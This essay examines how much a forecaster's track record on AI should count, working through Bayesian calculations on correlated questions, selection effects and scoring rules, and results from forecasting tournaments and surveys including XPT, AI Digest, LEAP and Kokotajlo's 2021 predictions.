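A worked example shows how much a short record should change a reader's mind. Suppose skilled AI forecasters are right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and unskilled ones on 50%, and that 10% of forecasters are skilled. One forecaster gets eight out of ten right. If the questions are independent, that result favours skill by

(0.7⁸ × 0.3²)/0.5¹⁰ = 5.3 to 1

The odds of skill were 1 to 9 before considering the record. Multiplying them by 5.3 gives 0.59 to 1, or a 37% probability of skill, so luck is still the more likely explanation for a record that most people would find impressive.

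Questions about AI are not independent. In 2023, a forecaster who expected fast progress might have answered yes to ten questions about test scores, coding ability and sales. When progress sped up in 2024, most of those answers would have proved right together. A forecaster who expected slow progress would have got most of them wrong, perhaps with equally good reasons. Sarma and colleagues note that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI. Correctly predicting all three shifts would be much weaker evidence of skill than three independent successes, because the same developments influenced all of them.

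Statisticians can estimate how many independent questions a correlated set is worth. The average of *n* independent outcomes has a variance of *σ*²/*n*. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of *r*, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. The correlated set is therefore about as informative as a smaller number of independent outcomes:

*n*ₑ = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With ten questions and a correlation of 0.5, *n*ₑ is about 1.8. Raising 5.3 to the power of 0.18 scales the evidence down to match, giving 1.35 to 1. That increases the probability that the forecaster is skilled from 10% to only about 13%.

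More questions of the same kind barely help, because the effective number of independent questions, *n*ₑ, can never exceed 1/*r*. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand questions provide less evidence than two independent ones. Even if a forecaster kept getting 80% of them right, the probability that they are skilled would never exceed 14%. Getting 80 out of 100 independent questions right would favour skill by about 18 million to 1.

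The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption. If it were 0.1, the ten questions would count as 5.3 independent ones, and the probability of skill would be 21%.

Scaling the evidence this way is also an approximation, because the correlation alone doesn't determine how likely eight out of ten is. Suppose the pace of progress raises or lowers a forecaster's whole hit rate, depending on whether it matches their outlook. A common model of this, the beta-binomial, gives evidence of 1.08 to 1 at the same correlation and leaves the probability of skill at 11%. Suppose instead that half the time a single event settles all ten questions the same way, and otherwise they are independent. A mixed result can then occur only when the questions are independent, so eight out of ten is still evidence of 5.3 to 1. Ten out of ten would be weaker evidence, at 1.45 to 1, because one lucky guess could have produced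 it. The beta-binomial seems closer to AI, since faster progress makes most milestones likelier without settling any of them, so even 13% may be too high.

### Records that people choose afterwards

In *Book Review* (2016), a blog post about Tetlock's book, a thousand chimps throw darts at a list of stocks, and the one that hits the next Google becomes a "superchimp". Similarly, if a thousand people answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about one will get all ten right and about 55 will get at least eight.

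The calculation above still holds if we heard about a forecaster only because they succeeded. But the 10% starting probability has to be the share of skilled people among everyone who made forecasts, including those nobody remembers. If that share is 1%, getting eight out of ten right raises the probability that the forecaster is skilled to only 5%.

Choosing which forecasts to count weakens the evidence for skill more. Suppose the forecaster made 20 predictions and later presents only ten, with eight hits and two misses. An unskilled forecaster who is right half the time will be able to present such a record 87% of the time, and a skilled one 99% of the time. Even if the questions are independent, the evidence for skill falls from 5.3:1 to 1.14:1. The probability of skill therefore rises only from 10% to 11%, but a reader who doesn't know about the other ten predictions will put it at 37%.

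A review of long-range predictions by the writer Dan Luu, quoted by Sempere, found that poor predictors often picked out a few past successes, or statements that vaguely resembled successes, and used them to promote their next predictions. Vague wording makes this easier. Tetlock observes that "could" or "might" can mean anything from about a 10% chance to an 85% chance, so a pundit who uses these words can claim credit if the event happens and deny having predicted it if it doesn't.

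Fame is poorer evidence of forecasting skill than a scored record. Tetlock compares Thomas Friedman, the *New York Times* columnist, with Bill Flack, a retired irrigation specialist from Nebraska who became a superforecaster. Flack gave probabilities for hundreds of questions, and neutral judges scored them. Nobody knows how accurate Friedman is, because his columns contain no probabilities to score. In Tetlock's research, skill at explaining events was only weakly correlated with skill at predicting them. When Tetlock's project invited well-known pundits to take part, more than 90% declined.

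The remedy is to choose forecasters by their results on one set of questions and judge them on another. Mellers and colleagues picked people by their results on the first 25 questions and followed them over the next 174. For an AI forecaster who became known through an old success, as Kokotajlo did with his 2021 essay, the equivalent is to give most weight to their later predictions.

### Easy questions and rare events

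A forecaster can score well on easy questions without contributing anything. If someone answers only questions where everyone else says 95%, also says 95%, and is well calibrated, their expected Brier score is 0.0475. If a second forecaster answers questions where everyone else says 50%, says 70% instead, and is also well calibrated, their expected score is 0.21. That is more than four times worse, even though only the second forecaster knows something that others don't.

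IARPA, not the research team, chose the tournament's questions. A superforecaster told Kokotajlo that IARPA selected questions whose reasonable answers lay between 10% and 90%, which would have excluded near-certainties. But participants could skip questions, and on average they attempted only 61% of them, so Mellers and colleagues still needed to compare people who had answered the same question.

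Skill is harder to judge when events are rare. Sempere's example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year shows why predicting no change so often succeeds. There is an 82% chance that ten years will pass without a catastrophe, and it takes 35 years before a forecaster who says 2% is more likely than not to be ahead of one who says 0%. The scoring is still correct, because ten uneventful years fit 0% slightly better than 2%, but they provide very little evidence either way.

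A harsher scoring rule doesn't expose overconfidence about a catastrophe any sooner. The logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to an event that occurs. Tetlock calls this kind of penalty "reputational death" and notes that the Brier score is more lenient. But the penalty applies only if the catastrophe happens, and until then a forecaster who says 0% scores better under both rules than one who gives a higher probability.

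In AI forecasting, a "no change" forecast usually predicts that the current trend will continue. Someone who always extended the long-run trend would have looked reliable until about 2024 and then fallen further behind actual progress each year. Someone who gave a break in the trend a 15% chance every year would have looked slightly worse for most of that time. Sempere suspects that forecasters in general may have adapted to a period of comparatively slow technological change, much as start-ups adapted to low interest rates. If so, selecting the forecasters with the best scores from that period would favour those who had adapted to it most.

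### Ways to get more out of a record

Asking forecasters about many rare events at once shows sooner which of them is more accurate. Fifty unrelated events, each with a 2% chance of happening this year, give as much evidence as one such event over fifty years. After a single year, the forecaster who says 2% would have a 64% chance of outscoring the one who says 0%. This is the main reason to use a proper scoring rule, one that rewards honest probabilities, across many questions. But the events have to be unrelated. Fifty questions about possible leaps in AI would mostly turn out the same way if one innovation drove them all.

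Asking everyone the same questions controls for differences in difficulty. According to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021), all the research groups in IARPA's programme used an identical set of questions, with lead times from a few weeks to several months. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament later put the same questions about AI to superforecasters and specialists. But the outcomes of those questions can still share a cause. If one forecaster expects fast progress and another slow, a few years of fast progress will make the first look better on almost every question they both answered.

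A forecaster also deserves more credit for correctly predicting something others thought unlikely. One way to measure this is to divide the probability the forecaster gave to what happened by the probability the crowd gave it. If the forecaster said 95% and the crowd said 90%, the event happening favours the forecaster by only 1.06 to 1, compared with 6 to 1 if the forecaster said 60% and the crowd said 10%.

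Bold forecasts that fail have to count too, because a reader can't tell a good forecaster from a bad one by the successes alone. When the event doesn't happen, the 60% forecaster's ratio is 0.4/0.9, or 0.44 to 1. Over ten independent predictions like this, three successes would leave the forecaster slightly behind the crowd, at 0.74 to 1, while four would put them ahead by 10 to 1. A forecaster can therefore be wrong more often than right and still be much better than the crowd.

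Bold forecasters sometimes say that they were right but early. Tetlock describes an expert who predicted in 1992 that Russia and Ukraine would be at war by 1997, with Crimea and the eastern provinces at stake and energy supplies used as a weapon. The expert scored terribly, but roughly those events took place in 2014, seventeen years after the deadline. Tetlock takes the case seriously as a sign that short-term scores can miss long-term insight. However, his study included experts with many different grand theories, and one of them was likely to look right eventually. The excuse is also much weaker for an AI timeline, where the date is the main thing being forecast.

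Graders could reduce the effect of the shared cause by asking questions that the overall pace of progress doesn't settle, such as which of two benchmarks AI systems will saturate first. The answers would be closer to independent evidence of skill. But a timeline is mostly a forecast of the pace itself, and the acceleration of 2024 was close to a single test of how well forecasters predict that pace.

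## Whether forecasting skill carries over to AI and to distant dates

Skill at forecasting world politics supports an AI timeline only if it carries over to AI and to forecasts made decades ahead instead of months. In several tournaments since 2021, people with good forecasting records on other subjects have answered questions about AI. Most of them underestimated progress at first, and in the largest tournament the superforecasters did worse on AI than the specialists. There is much less evidence on long lead times, and the best of it concerns things that change slowly.

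### Two tournaments that expected too little

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, ran one of the earliest tests. In 2021 he commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Models could then solve about 7% of MATH, a set of math contest problems. The forecasters expected 52% by 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly bold, but a Google model scored 50.3% in 2022. In *AI forecasting two years in*, he recalls that the first year's results fell in the far right tail of the forecasters' distributions, and that he and other experts he talked to had also underestimated progress.

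Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for 2023 and did much better. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reports that the contest's forecasters were too low again that year.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, some about the next two years and some about the year 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four tests of AI:

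| Test | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The specialists gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Better language models raised all four scores together, so the results aren't independent. If they were, multiplying the ratios would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1. With a correlation of 0.5, the four results would be worth only 1.6 independent ones, and the evidence would shrink to about 5 to 1. The specialists also forecast poorly, putting three-quarters of their probability on outcomes that didn't happen.

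The same forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, so they do not underestimate progress in every technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the specialists' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

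The specialists expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their better AI forecasts may come from knowing more about AI, or just from the enthusiasm people tend to have for their own field. Four results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th, and the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The institute explains that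 many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about variables that move slowly.

Combining forecasts helped much more than choosing between the groups. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, and that improvement was more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. Even the median did not clearly beat trend extrapolation.

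### What the missing correlation can show

The organisers also compared each person's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risks, including the risk from AI, and found correlations that were all close to zero. This is only weak evidence that short-run skill fails to carry over to the long run, because nobody yet knows which long-run estimates are accurate.

Suppose the right probability for some catastrophe is 5%. Skilled forecasters all say about 5%, while half the unskilled ones say 1% and the other half say 25%. The skilled forecasters' estimates fall between those of the two unskilled groups, so accuracy on other questions has no correlation with higher or lower estimates of the risk. The tournament's test relies on that correlation, so it would not detect the effect of skill, even though the skilled forecasters are much more accurate about the risk in this example.

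Noise is a further problem, especially for AI. The tournament on world politics implied a correlation of about 0.03 between one person's results on any two questions. If that holds here, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a 38-question record a reliability *R* of 0.54, and a four-question record a reliability of 0.11. Noise in the scores shrinks any correlation with something else:

observed correlation = true correlation × √*R*

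Suppose real forecasting skill had a correlation of 0.3 with low estimates of AI risk. Accuracy on the 38 questions would then have a correlation of about 0.22 with those estimates on average, which a study of 169 people could probably detect. For accuracy on the four AI questions, the correlation would be only 0.10, and with that many people anything below about 0.15 is hard to distinguish from zero. So the result is reasonable evidence against a strong link between general accuracy and views on AI risk, but very weak evidence about skill at forecasting AI in particular.

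The short-run questions also did little to separate the people most worried about AI from those least worried. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quotes its finding that the two groups largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. If both groups give similar answers, the outcomes can't show which group is right. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views, despite four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments.

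For now, a reader can't use accuracy on the tournament's short-run questions to choose between high and low estimates of AI risk. The tournament also has not yet tested whether short-run skill leads to accurate long-run forecasts.

### A better year for benchmark forecasts

Forecasts for 2025 went much better. Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked people to predict results for the end of 2025. The survey's 421 forecasters came mostly through social media and a newsletter. They were not typical, as half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, according to Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results.

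Some participants also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The last column shows how many of those ranges did contain it.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
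| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

Across the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of the ranges contained the result, almost exactly what good calibration requires. But this is a test on five results, not on hundreds of ranges. Everyone who answered the RE-Bench question was waiting for the same number, so a different result would have made many of their ranges wrong together. (Epoch AI also raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publishing its analysis, so the 86% may refer to the lower figure.)

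The FrontierMath forecast looks like the best of the set, but its accuracy was partly luck. OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model, while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the final result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. These errors partly cancelled in the overall median.

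That accident is more informative than the accurate median. The early group had to forecast across a sudden advance in reasoning and was much too low. The later group had already seen the advance and only had to judge how far it would go. Most of the year's apparent success probably came from judging how far a known advance would go. The forecasts in Steinhardt's first contest also looked one year ahead and were badly wrong, so short lead times alone don't explain why the 2025 forecasts did better. By then, forecasters had also seen several years of unexpectedly fast progress, and the survey mostly attracted people who expected more of it.

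Forecasts for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, missed for other reasons. Some forecasters thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because they would invite scrutiny. These forecasters had to predict what the companies would disclose as well as what their models could do. Others seem to have based their forecasts on the test's difficulty and ignored the trend in scores.

Forecasters did worse on the survey's questions about risk, which asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. On the three that resolved, the median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomous action and 30% for helping to create biological or similar weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% every time. On the weapons question, many people correctly doubted that models would devise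 truly new threats, but they also doubted that models would give non-experts meaningful help.

The largest error was in the revenue forecast. About 40% of the shortfall came from an old starting figure, because the survey used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. With figures from the end of the year, the companies' combined starting rate would have been about $6.4 billion, and the median forecast's implied growth of 3.4 times would have given $21.8 billion. Forecasters also underestimated growth, which was about 4.8 times.

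Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, made much the same mistake. She writes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she was too optimistic about almost every benchmark but underestimated revenue, predicting only about $17 billion. She notes that the usual warning is the opposite, that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how useful the systems will be.

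### The same benchmarks, different timelines

Survey respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about as well on the benchmark questions as those who expected them later. The first group averaged −0.014 and the second 0.059, where higher is better. The difference is tiny compared with the range of individual scores, which ran from about −6 to 2, and it was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.39).

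This is less odd than it sounds. A timeline based on benchmarks has two parts:

date of human-level AI = date when AI passes the benchmarks + remaining delay

The remaining delay covers everything the benchmarks leave out, such as working for months on a badly defined project. Suppose two forecasters both expect AI to pass today's hardest tests in 2028. One adds three years because they think those tests cover most of what matters, while the other adds twenty-five because they think the tests cover very little. Their timelines are 2031 and 2053, but their records on benchmark questions will be identical.

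Epoch AI compares Eli Lifland's and Ege Erdil's views on AGI timelines. Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, had a median of around 2031 at the time of the comparison, while Erdil has argued for timelines of several decades. Epoch attributes their disagreement mainly to how informative they think benchmarks are about progress towards human-level AI.

Benchmark forecasts can still provide some evidence about timelines. In the survey, people with shorter timelines tended to predict higher scores, so very slow or very fast progress would have been evidence for one side. Progress in 2025 was between those extremes. But no benchmark score measures the remaining delay, so even a long and excellent record of forecasting benchmarks would not resolve most of the disagreement between Lifland and Erdil.

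Questions about real use come closer to testing the delay than questions about benchmarks do. RE-Bench, for example, consists of seven tidy problems with quick feedback, while real AI research involves enormous bodies of code and many tasks at once. Revenue at least shows that customers find the systems worth paying for. Revenue in 2025 favoured the faster view, since even a group unusually optimistic about AI expected only about half the actual amount. But revenue can also grow because more firms buy the same product, so it is weak evidence of how close AI is to doing a researcher's whole job.

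To find better test questions, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Together, the groups looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds. A track record on such questions would be more useful than one on benchmarks that both groups expect AI to pass.

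### Results from 2026

AI Digest has since opened a survey for 2026, but its organisers can't settle the end-of-year questions until the year is over. Cotra has already checked her own forecasts partway through the year. In January, her median forecast for the longest time horizon METR would report by the end of 2026 was 24 hours, about five times the record at the time. By early March, she thought this was clearly too low.

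She had also described ten tasks that AI might manage by the end of the year, giving five of them about an 80% chance and five harder ones about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence (2026) reports that by 13 August AI had clearly managed two of the easier tasks, playing Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem in that year's mathematics olympiad. It had probably managed a third, making a simple visual novel. Of the harder tasks, it had arguably managed only one, writing a publishable mathematics paper, and some critics doubted that it could explain its results well enough to write the paper alone.

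Cotra's probabilities imply that AI should complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of December. The count in August fits that quite well, but a yes-or-no score doesn't show how early AI completed each task. It completed some of them months before the deadline, so Cotra estimates that milestones are arriving 30–50% faster than she predicted.

The errors also differ by subject. AI progress in mathematics was well ahead of Cotra's forecasts, while progress in organising events was roughly on track, with an AI-run wedding still far off. Formal proof checkers can verify many mathematical results, but a wedding plan is hard to check before the day. Cotra warns that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. She scored them with help from two AI models and sometimes had to choose between their verdicts.

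The best future evidence should come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects new forecasts every month from AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to continue it through 2028 and track whose forecasts prove accurate. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a working paper on the project, attributes about half the variation in forecasts to disagreement between people and about half to each person's own uncertainty, so even a perfect way of picking the right expert would leave about half the variation.

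LEAP has few results so far. An early comparison used LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult competitive-programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The error is in the same direction as in 2022, even though these forecasters had three more years of evidence.

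A second early result concerns forecasting itself. ForecastBench compares the accuracy of AI systems with that of superforecasters, whose forecasts date from 2024. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median forecast among LEAP's superforecasters was that AI would beat the 2024 superforecasters' accuracy in 2028. The experts' median was 2030 and the public's was 2033. A few months earlier, in October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* had made a linear extrapolation from past scores. The best model had a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081, and models were improving by about 0.016 a year. The extrapolation gave a parity date of late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

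In July 2026 the institute announced that AI had caught up. If that is right, the straight-line projection was only a few months too late, while all three groups in LEAP were at least a year too late. The superforecasters came closest, ahead of the AI experts. Because superforecasters know forecasting best, this is another case in which specialists expected the fastest change in their own field.

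The announcement is disputed, however. *The copier line*, which analyzes more than 423,000 forecasts from the benchmark, challenges what the benchmark's scores on prediction-market questions show. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that a new round of human forecasts would only temporarily address a basic flaw in the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, and it admits that its experience with AI models comes from a small sample.

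A separate contest partly supports both sides. In early 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus compared 173 bots with professional forecasters on 297 questions that resolved by May. The professionals were still ahead, but the gap had nearly closed. Even by this result, the experts' median of 2030 looks late.

### Forecasts that take decades to check

All of these results came within about three years of the forecasts. Short-range results arrive first, so a tournament's early findings are most informative about short lead times, even when it includes longer ones. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed forecasts commissioned in 2019, with lead times from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers.

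Old predictions could in theory fill the gap, but many are too vague to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* collected examples from the 1970s and 1980s. One clear forecast, from 1980, predicted that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was only 4% too high. But population is relatively easy to forecast because it changes slowly, and most of the people alive in 2000 had already been born by 1980.

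Even a precise forecast can become impossible to check. Open Philanthropy notes that a government agency may stop measuring the variable before the forecast date. With AI this can happen within months. The 2025 survey included a question about OpenAI's risk rating for persuasion that was never resolved, because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April. In July, halfway through the forecast period, the makers of OSWorld revised most of its tasks, which makes scores from before and after the change hard to compare.

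The most direct study of forecasts with long lead times is *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and well-informed generalists which countries would acquire nuclear weapons over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The last of these questions resolved in 2022.

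Specialists forecast more accurately than generalists about nuclear weapons but not about borders. Accuracy fell with time on both subjects, but it fell faster on borders, where specialists had shown no advantage at short range. Some knowledge therefore seems to stay useful for a very long time, and a short-range advantage for specialists may help identify the subjects where it does.

This finding may not apply to AI, even though the specialists did better on AI in the 2022 tournament. To give forecasters a fair chance, the study included a variable only if fewer than 25% of cases changed over 25 years. A country that wants a bomb needs reactors or centrifuges, which take years to build and haven't changed much in principle. AI systems regularly go from answering almost none of a benchmark's questions correctly to answering nearly all of them within a few years, and the methods behind the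 improvement change too.

The study's results are also fragile, as Tetlock and colleagues admit. The samples were small, the measure of expertise was crude, and forecasters had little time to think. To test how much the results depended on particular events, they considered how the results would have changed if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. A single event can change who appears skilled, which is an even greater problem for AGI because everyone is forecasting the same event.

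Long-range forecasts can at least be checked for consistency while everyone waits. If an event has the same chance *f* of happening every year, and the years are independent, its chance of happening within *T* years is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

An event with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 63% chance of happening at least once in a century. Some people add up the yearly chances and get 100%, or carry the 1% over unchanged. Either error can make a forecaster's estimates for a century badly wrong even if their estimates for a single year are accurate.

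The participants in the 2022 tournament failed an even simpler check. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes a follow-up survey about extremely fast economic growth, defined as world output rising in some year to more than 15% above its previous peak. The superforecasters' median probability was 3.8% by 2070 and 3% by 2100. The AI specialists' medians were 15% and 5%. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the probability for 2100 can't be lower. If every respondent had been consistent, the medians would have been too. The survey offered no reward for accuracy and people may have rushed it, but superforecasters rarely make such basic mistakes when they forecast next year's elections.

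The formula also shows how little of a long-range forecast a short-range record can test. In the main tournament, superforecasters put the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists at 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. A constant yearly chance that produced 1% by 2030 would give only 3.5% by 2050 and 9% by 2100. Their forecasts imply that the yearly chance rises from about 0.13% before 2030 to 1.1% over the next twenty years and 2.3% after that. Almost all of the long-range forecast depends on this rise, and no result before 2030 can test it.

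Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warned that ordinary tournaments suit such long-run questions badly, because feedback is slow and good short-run substitutes are hard to find. The 2022 tournament therefore paid people on these questions partly for predicting what other participants would say. Those who predicted others' answers best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. The method gives people a reason to think carefully, but it can't reveal an error that nearly everyone shares, such as the low forecasts for AI benchmarks in the same tournament.

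The next large set of answers is due in 2030, including the answer to whether Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. The AI specialists put the probability at 9%, though only five of them answered, and the superforecasters put it at 1%. A yes would favour the specialists by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

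## One forecaster's record across several innovations

Most tournament results on AI cover only a year or two, which is rarely long enough for the source of progress to change. Testing the fourth premise, that a forecaster's skill will last through the next innovations, requires a forecaster whose predictions span several innovations. Daniel Kokotajlo is the best-known example. He published his essay "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and wrote each part by asking what would plausibly follow from the year before. Collier (2026) reviewed the essay with him for the magazine Asterisk in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

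### What the 2021 essay got right and wrong

Kokotajlo expected developers to turn models that predict text into chatbots. Next, models would write "notes to self" before answering, now called chain of thought. After that, developers would link models into "bureaucracies" whose members call on each other and review each other's work, much as agent software does today. He wrote that by 2025 the excitement would be about running models for longer rather than making them bigger, and that the age of the AI assistant would arrive in 2026. He also predicted training runs costing over $100 million and enough revenue in 2023 to pay for them. OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $2 billion at the end of that year. He also foresaw the American fight with China over chips, but expected it in 2024, two years later than it happened.

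Kokotajlo's largest miss was AI propaganda. He expected it to grow so much that by 2026 American liberals and conservatives would be using separate sets of technology. He told Collier that he was probably wrong about this, although he thinks outsiders can't really measure how much bots influence people. He also expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024 as new factories opened, but nearly all the factories were late and the shortage got worse. He imagined assistants that would play video games with their users, but processing a game's images turned out to be expensive. He says he should have done more rough arithmetic about whether any company would pay for it.

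Kokotajlo did best at predicting what language models would do next and worst on politics and industry, with some exceptions. He was right about chip controls, which are a political matter, and he underestimated how widely people would use AI, expecting hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users in 2026 where he now counts billions. His record can't be scored exactly. He says his forecasts about factories weren't quantitative enough to judge properly, and that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

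### Right about agents, wrong about the route

Kokotajlo predicted that useful agents would appear in 2025, and they did. But he thought developers would build them by training language models to play games, especially Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. Developers instead trained models on mathematics, coding and web research. An AI called Cicero played Diplomacy well in 2022, but today's agents did not come from it.

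A Brier score wouldn't reflect any of this, because the answer to "will there be useful agents by the end of 2025?" is yes. That answer isn't enough to support the fourth premise, which is about whether the same forecaster will be right after the route changes again. He may have reasoned that companies badly wanted agents and already had reinforcement learning and language models, so some combination of the two would probably work, with or without Diplomacy. Or he may have had a wrong theory that happened to produce the right year.

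The first explanation seems more likely, since developers did combine those two ingredients and he was wrong only about the training tasks. His propaganda forecast, by contrast, failed even though he still thinks the techniques he described would work. He suspects that technology companies became less willing to take political sides. We should therefore score his forecasts by their outcomes, but use the reasons behind those outcomes to judge which new forecasts his score supports. On that basis, his record supports forecasts about the next step in language models much better than it supports forecasts about how governments will react.

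### Counting transitions instead of years

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) lists "previous forecasting successes" among the things that informed its scenario. When Collier asked Kokotajlo how far the 2021 essay should persuade her that he is right in general, he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either."

His reason was that *AI 2027* is easier in that it looks fewer years ahead, but harder in that it covers more technological transitions. He counts three in the essay: from predicting text to generating it, then to chain of thought, then to agents. *AI 2027* adds large organisations of agents, models that keep learning while in use, completely new architectures and an intelligence explosion.

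Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating a success rate from a few trials, makes the difference concrete. After *s* successes in *n* attempts, it gives the next attempt a chance of

(*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

The rule assumes that every success rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the start. If Kokotajlo handled all three transitions well, the chance that he handles the next one well is 4/5. For all of the next four it is

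4/5 × 5/6 × 6/7 × 7/8 = 1/2

The fractions rise because each further success would be more evidence of skill. Counting years gives a higher estimate. After five good years, the probability of three more would be 6/9, or 67%.

The figure of one half depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Next transition | All of the next four |
|---|---|---|
| Three successes, nothing else known | 80% | 50% |
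| Agents count as a failure because the route was wrong | 60% | 21% |
| One insight produced all three successes, so they count as one | 67% | 33% |
| Propaganda and chip factories count as two extra failures | 57% | 17% |
| A typical forecaster handles one transition in five | 50% | 11% |

The last row accounts for readers singling Kokotajlo out after he had succeeded. Few people writing about AI's future in 2021 expected what happened, so this row starts from a low estimate, equivalent to one earlier success and four earlier failures, instead of Laplace's even start.

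The weakest assumption in all five rows is that the transitions are alike. Each step in the essay extended an existing technology, and Kokotajlo says he found them by asking what the obvious next step was. That question is much harder to answer for a completely new architecture, and an intelligence explosion has no precedent. If a reader accepts Laplace's 57% for the first three new transitions together but gives the intelligence explosion 20% on other grounds, the chance of all four falls to 11%, mostly for reasons unrelated to Kokotajlo's record.

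Other people may deserve some of the credit. Kokotajlo based his model sizes on trends that Ajeya Cotra and others had studied, and he doesn't remember whether anyone was already working on agent frameworks. If many people at AI companies privately expected the same sequence, his success is evidence for their shared outlook more than for his own skill. In that case, the outlook's failures count too. Kokotajlo told Collier that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a few others at OpenAI and Anthropic had expected AGI by now. He considers them a small minority compared with the many people who dismissed AGI as science fiction, and names Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, as one of those who were most right. Legg forecast AGI in the late 2020s, so it is too early to tell whether he was right.

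### How *AI 2027* did in its first year

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) is a better test than the essay because the scenario contained numbers. The group compared each quantity's actual pace of change with the pace the scenario predicted. Overall, the measured quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

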